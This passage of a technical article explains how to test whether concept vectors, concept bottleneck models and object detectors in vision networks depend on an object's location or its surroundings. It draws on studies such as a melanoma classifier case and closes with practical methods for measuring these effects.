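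Their version describes each patch with two sets of features. One set should change little between neighbouring patches, and the other captures local details such as edges and small objects. If $z_i$ is the list of smooth feature strengths at patch $i$, the training penalty for the first set includes

$$\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij} \, \|z_i - z_j\|^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and $w_{ij}$ is the weight given to each pair. The penalty depends on which patches are next to each other, not on where they are in the frame, so it uses the layout without introducing separate weights for each location.

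Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 with photographs of everyday scenes. For each kind of object or region, they scored the feature that detected it best by comparing its performance with that of a linear classifier. In one common type of sparse autoencoder, the smoothing raised this score from 57.5 to 65.4. It also raised a measure of how consistently the features followed the boundaries between regions from 15.5 to 25.9.

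The drawback was that most versions reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially details that change quickly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues accept this in exchange for more interpretable features, but it could matter for a concept that covers only one or two patches. DINOv2 is also a transformer, so the improvement may not be the same size in convolutional networks. However, neighbouring locations in a convolutional network have overlapping receptive fields, which gives some reason to expect that smoothing would help there too.

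## Does a concept detector respond to the object or to its surroundings?

Using the same weights at every location limits how much a car's position affects a "car" vector, but the vector can still respond to the road beneath the car. In the tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, pooling barely reduced the vectors' reliance on the background.

A detector has locality if it relies on evidence at or near the object it names. To separate this from spatial dependence, let $g(o, p, s)$ be the response to an object $o$ at place $p$ with surroundings $s$. The detector is spatially dependent if the response changes with $p$ while $o$ and $s$ stay the same. It lacks locality if the response changes with $s$ while $o$ and $p$ stay the same. All four combinations are possible:

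| | Relies on the object | Relies on the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Works anywhere | A "striped" vector that responds to stripes wherever they are | A "car" vector that responds to roads wherever they are |
| Works in one place | A "striped left" vector that responds only to stripes on the left | A detector for "the left shape is a square" that also responds to the shape on the right |

It is hard to move an object in a photograph without changing its surroundings. Moving a boat from the bottom of the frame to the top, for example, takes it out of the water and puts it in the sky.

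In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors that should work anywhere and, like those in *Net2Vec*, score every location with the same channel weights. They tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks, both convolutional and transformer, by pasting test objects onto new backgrounds and measuring how well the region marked by the vector overlapped with the object. Horses, cows and sheep scored 10 to 18% lower against machinery than on a mixture of backgrounds. On roads, the same three animals scored within about 1% of the mixture, although Schwalbe and colleagues warn especially about animals there.

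The overlap also falls when a vector marks part of the background by mistake, so a background of cluttered machinery could lower the score even if the vector found the horse equally well. Training the vectors on randomised backgrounds improved their results on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original ones, so at least part of the problem came from the probe dataset.

### Locality in concept bottleneck models

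A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the image, such as "white tail", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The concepts are supposed to explain the classification. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that this implicitly assumes the model both detects and locates the concepts.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the assumption. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict the concept. Let $g_j(x)$ be the model's prediction for concept $j$, between 0 and 1, and $L_j$ the concept's local region in image $x$. The first of their three metrics, locality leakage, is the average over all concepts of

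$$\max_{x' \,:\, x' = x \text{ on } L_j} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|$$

This is the largest possible change in the prediction from altering only pixels outside the region. Raman and colleagues search for it by following the gradient.

The second metric, locality intervention, compares $x$ with other real images in which concept $j$ has the same true value, and again takes the largest difference. This avoids unnatural images, but the images are matched only on that label. If one shows a whole apple and another shows an apple half hidden by a bowl, the predictions may differ even if the detector doesn't rely on the background.

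The third metric, locality masking, covers part of the image with a blank patch. It compares the effect of covering the concept's own region with the effect of covering another concept's region elsewhere in the image. If a detector has locality, the first effect should be large and the second small.

The synthetic images have one, two, four or eight fixed locations, each with a triangle or a square. The concepts are statements such as "the left shape is a square", so the detectors have to be spatially dependent. The shapes are independent of each other, so the shape on the right does not help predict the one on the left. Convolutional models with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 with seven layers. The seven-layer models still had a leakage of 1.0 when models of all depths had the same number of parameters or the same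 receptive field size. But in fully connected networks, more layers did not consistently increase leakage.

Leakage measures the worst case, and masking gives quite different results for the same kind of model. The table includes two newer designs: concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, and probabilistic models, which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors. It also includes a label-free model, which needs no human concept labels. The bird photographs are labelled with attributes such as wing colour, and the everyday scenes with ten kinds of object.

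| Images | Model | Leakage | Change when concept is covered | Change when another concept is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | Probabilistic | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Standard, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
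| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the synthetic images, changing carefully chosen pixels away from the right shape could overturn the standard model's predictions, but covering another shape hardly affected them. The model therefore relies mostly on the right shape in practice. Raman and colleagues recommend the two newer designs, partly because they have less leakage. But in those models, covering the wrong shape changed the prediction almost as much as covering the right one, so they do worse than the standard model on the masking metric.

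For the birds, it made almost no difference which part was covered. The standard model could usually still predict the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the body's colour. This is a clearer failure than the high leakage on synthetic images, because it doesn't depend on pixels chosen to fool the model.

More varied training images helped. When the training set contained half of the available combinations of concepts, the intervention metric fell to 0.06 for eight shapes and to 0.14 for the birds and the everyday scenes. Changing the training procedure helped less. Penalising large weights reduced leakage to 0.5 only when it also reduced accuracy, and adversarial training, which adds deliberately disruptive images, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend large datasets with varied combinations and, where possible, smaller models.

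They also prove a theorem about when a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose the model already knows some concepts perfectly, and there are $s$ clues of the form "if the breast is white, so is the tail". Each clue applies to at least a share $\beta$ of images and is right at least $1 - \alpha$ of the time when it applies. If we go through the clues in order and follow the first that applies, the theorem limits the error to

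$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

With ten clues that each apply to 30% of images and are wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue fails to apply, which is valid only if the clues are independent. Concepts that all predict a white tail will often occur together, and ten clues that always apply together are no better than one. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, and training may not find it. The theorem still explains why varied combinations should help, since they make the clues less reliable.

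Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, try to enforce locality during training. Their label-free model uses CLIP to help learn a typical example of each concept, then measures how well each location matches it. A penalty trains the concept's prediction to depend on the locations that match. Jeon and colleagues report better localisation with about the same classification accuracy. The model averages its channels over the grid before predicting the concepts and has no separate weights for each location, so the penalty has to change the channels or which of them the concept predictor uses.

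### Why a peak doesn't show where the evidence is

A map of activations shows where a channel is active, but the evidence may be elsewhere in the image because each activation depends on its whole receptive field. Neighbouring receptive fields also overlap more in deeper layers. With three-by-three filters and no downsampling, two neighbouring receptive fields share two of their three columns after one layer and 20 of their 21 after ten.

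The peak can also move away from its cause. The filter described earlier, which copies the value from the location to its right, moves every activation one step to the left, so five such layers would move the peak five steps. A peak therefore shows only that the evidence is somewhere in the receptive field, which in a late layer may cover the whole image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked in CLIP's vision transformer for features that are most active away from the image patches that cause the activation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and traced each feature's activation back to the patches that contributed to it. A feature they labelled "despair" was most active on an empty patch of floor, but the activation came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. To check the tracing, they started from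 a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The traced patches restored the features' activations better than the patches where the features were most active.

They then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted the non-local ones, whose peaks did not match the traced evidence. These were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the judgement was subjective and the first 100 features are not a random sample. This type of autoencoder trains its earliest features to work without the later ones, so the first 100 may be unusually broad.

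The figure doesn't carry over to convolutional networks, because attention can move information between any two patches in a single layer, while a convolution moves it only between nearby locations. In an early convolutional layer, the peak has to be close to its cause. In late layers, where receptive fields are large, the peak can be far from its cause, but how often this happens would have to be measured separately.

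### Context in object detectors

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, so we can measure how much of the evidence for a detection lies outside the box. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) measured this for single channels in four convolutional networks. The method starts from the score of one detected object and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Following only the part that passes through one channel gives a map of that channel's evidence. The channel's context score is the share of positive evidence outside the object's box or mask, averaged over images.

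To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds and measured how much each channel's contribution changed. The context scores typically differed from the measured change by 16 to 20 percentage points. Scores from plain activation maps differed by 36 to 48 points because they overestimated the use of context. For example, a channel for spotted skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box in question.

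The object detector YOLOv6 used channels for dogs as evidence for frisbees. In one photograph, it no longer detected the frisbee after Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect otherwise. Removing "person" channels affected surfboard detection more than removing "surfboard" channels affected person detection. This matches the training images, in which 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

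Other detectors also depend on context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including transformers, on altered photographs. Moving an object within its own picture reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, to 94% of its original value. Placing objects on new natural backgrounds reduced it to between 78 and 93%, depending on the detector, and increased the number of missed objects by 90 to 227%. The two tests used different sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these detectors depend more on an object's surroundings than on its position. Moving an object also changes what is next to it, so even the small loss in the first test may not be due to position.

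The new backgrounds mainly caused the detectors to propose no box for some objects. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one roughly correct candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%.

Pasting an object onto a new background can create artefacts, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted the objects in unaltered photographs by how typical they were of the scene. Compared with the middle fifth, average precision was 23 to 35% lower for the least typical fifth and 6 to 14% lower for the most typical fifth. The drop for the most typical objects would be surprising if typical surroundings simply helped detection. They suggest that detectors learn to rely on narrow regularities in familiar scenes, such as an object's usual size or lighting. But objects in familiar scenes may also be harder to detect for other reasons,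 such as being small or crowded together.

Training on altered images reduced the problem. For one detector, adding about 11,000 of them (9% of the training set) reduced missed objects in ordinary photographs by 9 to 21%.

### When context is legitimate evidence

If the aim is to guess correctly what is in the image, ignoring context would be a mistake. Let $c$ mean that the object is a frisbee, $o$ its appearance and $s$ its surroundings. By Bayes' rule,

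$$\frac{P(c \mid o, s)}{P(\text{not } c \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid c, s)}{P(o \mid \text{not } c, s)} \times \frac{P(c \mid s)}{P(\text{not } c \mid s)}$$

The last factor is the odds that the object is a frisbee, judged before looking at the object itself. Suppose they are 1 to 1 with a dog nearby and 1 to 10 without one. If the object is a blurred disc, and a frisbee is twice as likely to look like that as anything else is, the chance that it is a frisbee is 67% with the dog and 17% without it. If a clear view makes the appearance 1,000 times as likely for a frisbee, the chances are 99.9% and 99.0%.

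A detector should rely heavily on context when the object is hard to see and very little when it is clear. If it misses a clearly visible frisbee because there is no dog in the image, it is giving context too much weight. Even a detector that weighs context well can make errors in places where objects appear together more or less often than in its training images, such as a park where people play frisbee without dogs.

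Raman and colleagues argue that predicting a concept from its surroundings is a fault even when the prediction is right, because the concept no longer shows what the model based its decision on. In some of the bird photographs, the tail is hidden. Guessing its colour from the breast may be sensible, but a user who reads "white tail" will reasonably think the model saw one. The guess can also distort the classification. If the class predictor treats "white breast" and "white tail" as two pieces of evidence, it counts the breast twice when the tail prediction is copied from the breast.

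Raman and colleagues' definition of a local region cannot by itself determine which pixels are legitimate evidence. If breast and tail always had the same colour in the dataset, the breast pixels would also be a smallest set from which to predict the tail's colour. In practice, they use the annotated positions of the parts, which depend on people's understanding of what a tail is. For a concept such as "beach", the relevant region may be the whole image, leaving no surroundings to exclude.

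## How should spatial dependence be tested in practice?

Real image sets often contain both concepts that belong to a fixed part of the frame and concepts that can appear anywhere. Nicolson and colleagues worked with such a set when they trained concept vectors for a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. They modelled the case on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, whose images are not public. They also reviewed other work that uses concept vectors in medical imaging and computer vision, and almost none of it had checked for spatial dependence.

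### A melanoma classifier

The network was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and then on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, so it scored a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen other lesion 91% of the time.

The probe images came from a second collection, derm7pt, in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for three possible confounders, features unrelated to the disease that a network might use anyway. These were dark corners (left by a circular aperture), dark borders (blacked-out rectangles) and rulers. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 vectors, each with a different random set of negatives.

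With random negatives, the vectors for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using negatives that the experts had labelled "absent" raised this to 60 to 75%. Vectors for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, perhaps because the confounders are simpler. Random negatives can also contain the concept, which limits the accuracy. If half of them did, even a perfect detector would score only 75%, because it would classify those negatives as positives.

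The spatial norms for the medical concepts were highest in the centre of the frame in every layer. This fits the dataset, in which lesions must be centred. But skin photographs probably also differ most from each other in the centre, so a vector that separates two random sets of them could have a similar map. The central peak is therefore weak evidence that these vectors represent the medical concepts.

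In the earlier layers, the norms for dark corners were high in the corners, and those for dark borders were high along the top. Both patterns faded in later layers, where the vectors also became less accurate. Dark borders can be on any side, so Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the border vector represented only those at the top. They retrained the confounder vectors on images flipped at random, horizontally, vertically or both.

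The flips raised the accuracy for all three confounders but barely changed the map for dark borders. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the original probe images were biased towards one side and that the network represents dark borders asymmetrically. The higher accuracy doesn't prove the bias, because flipping also makes the training images more varied. The uneven map is harder to explain without an asymmetry in the network, because even if all 70 images had the border at the top, random vertical flips would leave it there in only about 35, give or take 4.

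Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret the TCAV scores for the medical concepts, although the scores looked convincing. Irregular features raised the melanoma output, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many concepts agreed across layers. They declined because the vectors trained with random negatives hardly detected their concepts, and among the vectors trained with "absent" negatives, those for opposite concepts were often the most similar. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept.

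They attribute this to the two concepts' shared negatives, which had no visible vessels. Both vectors may therefore simply encode the presence of vessels. To train a vector for regular vessels, a researcher would need negatives with irregular ones.

For the confounders, they concluded that the network appears sensitive to dark corners, but called the evidence weak because the scores varied widely. They drew no conclusion about rulers. After the flips, the ruler score was above the random baseline in one layer and below it in the network's last block, although the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. If the melanoma network kept ResNet50's usual final layers, each vector's score in that last block can only be 0 or 1, so the disagreement between layers may not mean much.

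None of these results show whether the melanoma output changes when a dark border moves from one side to the other. To find out, a researcher has to test the output separately from the vector, and both tests need suitable images.

### Decide whether place belongs to the concept

Before training anything, the researcher should write down whether location is part of the concept and what result to expect. High norms in the corners are desirable for dark corners but would be a warning sign for rulers. Without a prediction, either result is easy to justify afterwards.

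The researcher also has to choose which locations to compare. A few large regions are usually better than many small ones, because each region needs its own test images. With 100 images per region and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference between two regions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Dividing the frame into nine regions would take 900 images just to reach that precision.

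### Control location in both sets of images

The positive examples should show the concept equally often in each region, unless location is part of the concept, in which case they should show it only in the intended region. The negative examples need the same layout, as a made-up case with two locations shows.

Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to any object. Every positive image has one striped object on the left and nothing on the right. The table shows the unscaled weights, which are the average activations for the positive images minus those for the negative images.

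| Objects in the negatives | Stripe weights (left, right) | Object weights (left, right) | Response to a striped object on the left | Response to a striped object on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects on both sides | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| One solid object on the left | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

With the first set of negatives, the vector also encodes an empty right side. This doubles the gap between left and right, and the extra gap is unrelated to stripes. The second set of negatives removes this extra gap.

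Researchers can't place objects freely in photographs, but they can instead grey out the same part of the positives and negatives. If the test compares the middle with the edges, the two masks should leave the same area visible, because a version that showed more stripes could produce a stronger response for that reason alone. In an image 224 pixels wide, this makes the middle a square about 158 pixels wide.

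Flipping the probe images is an easy way to balance left with right and top with bottom. Including all four versions of each image is safer than flipping at random, which can leave an imbalance by chance. But flips can't balance the middle against the edges, and left-right flips would ruin a probe dataset for "stripes on the left".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a test loses its diagnostic value if the vector was trained on images altered in the same way. A vector trained on flipped images should therefore be tested differently, such as on images where the object has been moved.

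### Train flattened and pooled vectors on the same images

Training both a flattened and a pooled vector helps to find the source of a location effect. If the flattened vector responds differently to stripes on the left and on the right but the pooled vector does not, the flattened vector's separate weights at each location are probably the source. If both respond differently, the channel values probably change with position, or the test images differ in some other way. If neither does, any effect is too small for the test to detect.

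Next, the researcher should measure accuracy on new images separately for each location, because a high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy at one location. Suppose a vector correctly classifies 95% of images with stripes on the left and 55% of those with stripes on the right. If the stripes are on the left in 80% of the striped test images, the vector's combined accuracy on these images is 87%.

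A difference in accuracy can also come from the threshold. Within each side, a vector might give every striped image a higher response than any unstriped one, but its responses might be lower overall on the right. A single threshold for both sides would then miss some stripes on the right. We can calculate the area under the ROC curve separately for each location to identify this case, because that measure does not depend on a threshold.

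There is little point in testing a vector for spatial dependence if it is inaccurate everywhere. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on vectors with test accuracy of at least 90%, far above what the medical concepts reached.

The researcher should examine maps of the spatial norms after these checks, because an even map does not guarantee equal responses. The researcher should look at maps of individual vectors as well as their average, and compare them with maps for vectors that separate two random sets. In the melanoma case, this comparison would help show how much of the central peak is related to the medical concepts.

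### Repeat with new negatives

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* measures how much a vector changes with the choice of negatives by training many vectors with the same positives and adding up the variances of all their weights:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \sum_{j} \text{Var}(v_j) \approx \frac{a}{N} + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of negatives for each vector, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the measurements. In theory, $b$ should be close to zero. The experiments used between 10 and 300 negatives, with 50 vectors for each value of $N$. The table shows the fitted curves for one of ResNet-50's middle layers, averaged over "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and the variances calculated from them.

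| Training method | Fitted variance | 50 negatives | 300 negatives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.254 | 0.126 | 51% |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.548 | 0.498 | 9% |
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.155 | 0.035 | 78% |

The difference of averages comes closest to the theory. The support vector machine, the default in the original code, hardly benefits from more negatives in this range. Its training is partly random, which may account for some of the remaining variance. Researchers who use it will probably gain more by changing the method than by collecting more negatives.

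The paper recommends using the difference of averages, with as many negative examples as is practical, whenever the direction of the vector matters, as it does for both spatial norms and responses to different locations.

TCAV scores need a different approach, because they count only the signs of the directional derivatives. For some images the derivative is close to zero, so a slight change in the vector can reverse its sign. Adding negatives makes the vector more stable, but these borderline images can keep the score unstable. With logistic regression in the same layer, the fitted variance of the score was

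$$\frac{0.0396}{N} + 0.00134$$

Most of this variance comes from the constant once $N$ is above 30. Averaging the scores of $s$ independent vectors is more effective because it divides the whole variance by $s$. For example, with 300 negatives, the score of one vector trained on all of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.038, while the average score of six vectors trained on 50 negatives each would have a standard deviation of about 0.019.

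The derivatives themselves do become more stable in proportion to $1/N$, so it is useful to scale every vector to length one and report the derivatives' average size next to the TCAV score.

### Vary the positives and the layer too

Changing the negative images can't reveal a bias in the positive ones. All 30 vectors for dark borders used the same positive images, so if most of those images had the border at the top, the vectors could be very similar and still misrepresent borders elsewhere.

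*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* also reports experiments in which vectors generally became more stable as the number of positives grew. When positives are scarce, the researcher can draw a new sample from them for each repeat, or train on two separate halves and compare the maps. If the maps differ in where the weight is, the pattern probably comes from the particular images. Agreement is less informative, since both halves can have the same bias.

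Results can also change from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for 96 combinations of concept and class in eight blocks of a ResNet-50. For about 14% of the combinations, at least a quarter of the layers gave scores in the opposite direction from the rest. They leave open which layer to believe and how to combine the layers' scores into one answer for the whole network. Until there is a good rule for this, it is better to report every layer tested than to choose one after seeing the results.

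The last convolutional layer is a special case. If the network averages its channels over the grid and then applies one linear layer, with weight $w_{k,d}$ from channel $d$ to class $k$, the directional derivative is

$$\nabla h_k(a) \cdot v = \sum_{d} \frac{w_{k,d}}{HW} \sum_{h,w} v_{h,w,d}$$

In this layer, the derivative depends only on the sum of each channel's weights, so TCAV cannot detect how a flattened vector distributes those weights across the grid. Earlier layers don't have this limitation as long as a non-linear step follows them.

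### Compare the locations directly

To see whether a class depends on a concept's location, a researcher can train one vector for each location and compute their TCAV scores for that class. The researcher should then test whether the difference between the scores is significant. Testing each score against the random baseline does not show this. For example, if the scores are 0.60 for left stripes and 0.56 for right stripes, only the first might differ significantly from the baseline, yet the difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

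With enough repeats, though, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. With the fitted variance above, 50 negatives per vector and 30 vectors per location, a difference of about 0.03, or three images in a hundred, would be significant at p < 0.01. The result should therefore include the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

For the vector's responses, the researcher can report the area under the ROC curve for left against right, as before. Another measure compares the effect of moving the concept with the effect of removing it. Let $\bar{r}_L$ and $\bar{r}_R$ be the average responses with the concept on the left and on the right, and $\bar{r}_0$ the average response without it. If the response is stronger on the left, we can calculate

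$$E = \frac{\bar{r}_L - \bar{r}_R}{\bar{r}_L - \bar{r}_0}$$

$E$ is 0 when the concept's location makes no difference on average, and 1 when moving the concept to the right lowers the response as much as removing it would. In the first made-up example, with stripes in a layer of two locations, $E$ is 1 for the flattened vector trained on left stripes and 0 for the one trained on both sides.

### Move the object and measure the output

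Comparing vectors can suggest that the network's output depends on place, but it can't settle the question. Nicolson points out that a gradient measures how the output would change after a tiny change in a feature, not how much the network used that feature. A more direct test is to paste the same object into the same background at two places and compare the outputs. For pair $i$ and class $k$, the difference is

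$$\Delta_i = y_k(x_i^{L}) - y_k(x_i^{R})$$

where $y_k$ is the class output before conversion into a probability. The two images share an object and a background, so the object's size and colour can't explain the difference. Its immediate surroundings still change, and one side of the background may suit the object better. Repeating each pair with the background mirrored gives both sides the same scenery on average.

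The average of $\Delta_i$ can be zero even when the output depends on the object's position, because some objects may produce a higher output on the left and others on the right. The researcher should also report how much $\Delta_i$ varies and how often the predicted class changes.

In ResNet50, the object should move by a multiple of 32 pixels so that its alignment with the sampling grid stays the same. A few smaller shifts then show how much variation comes from alignment alone. The object should stay entirely inside the frame, and some image pairs should keep it well away from the border, where padding has more influence.

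This test would suit the melanoma case well because Nicolson and colleagues define the dark-border concept as a blacked-out rectangle, so an artificial rectangle should be a fair substitute for a real border. A researcher could add a black rectangle to the top, bottom, left or right of the same photograph without covering the lesion. If the melanoma output changed by the same amount each time, the network would be using dark borders regardless of their position. If it changed only when the rectangle was at the top, the effect would depend on position.

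### Matching the test to the question

It is a separate and easier question whether the layer contains information about the concept's location. A linear classifier can test this if it is trained on images that all contain the concept and are labeled with its location. Retraining it with shuffled labels gives the accuracy expected from guessing. The table lists the test for each of the three questions.

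| Question | Test | Evidence for "yes" | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we recover the concept's location from the layer? | Train a linear classifier to predict the location from the activations, flattened and pooled, and test it on new images | Accuracy clearly above the shuffled baseline | Other differences between the images, such as object size or background |
| Does the concept vector depend on location? | Compare its responses to matched images with the concept in different places, over repeated sets of negatives and positives | A consistent difference that is large compared with the effect of removing the concept | A biased set of positives shared by all the vectors, or negatives with a different layout |
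| Does the network's output depend on location? | Move the same object within paired images and compare the class output | Changes larger than those from small shifts, also with mirrored backgrounds | New surroundings, pasting artefacts or an object cut off by the frame |
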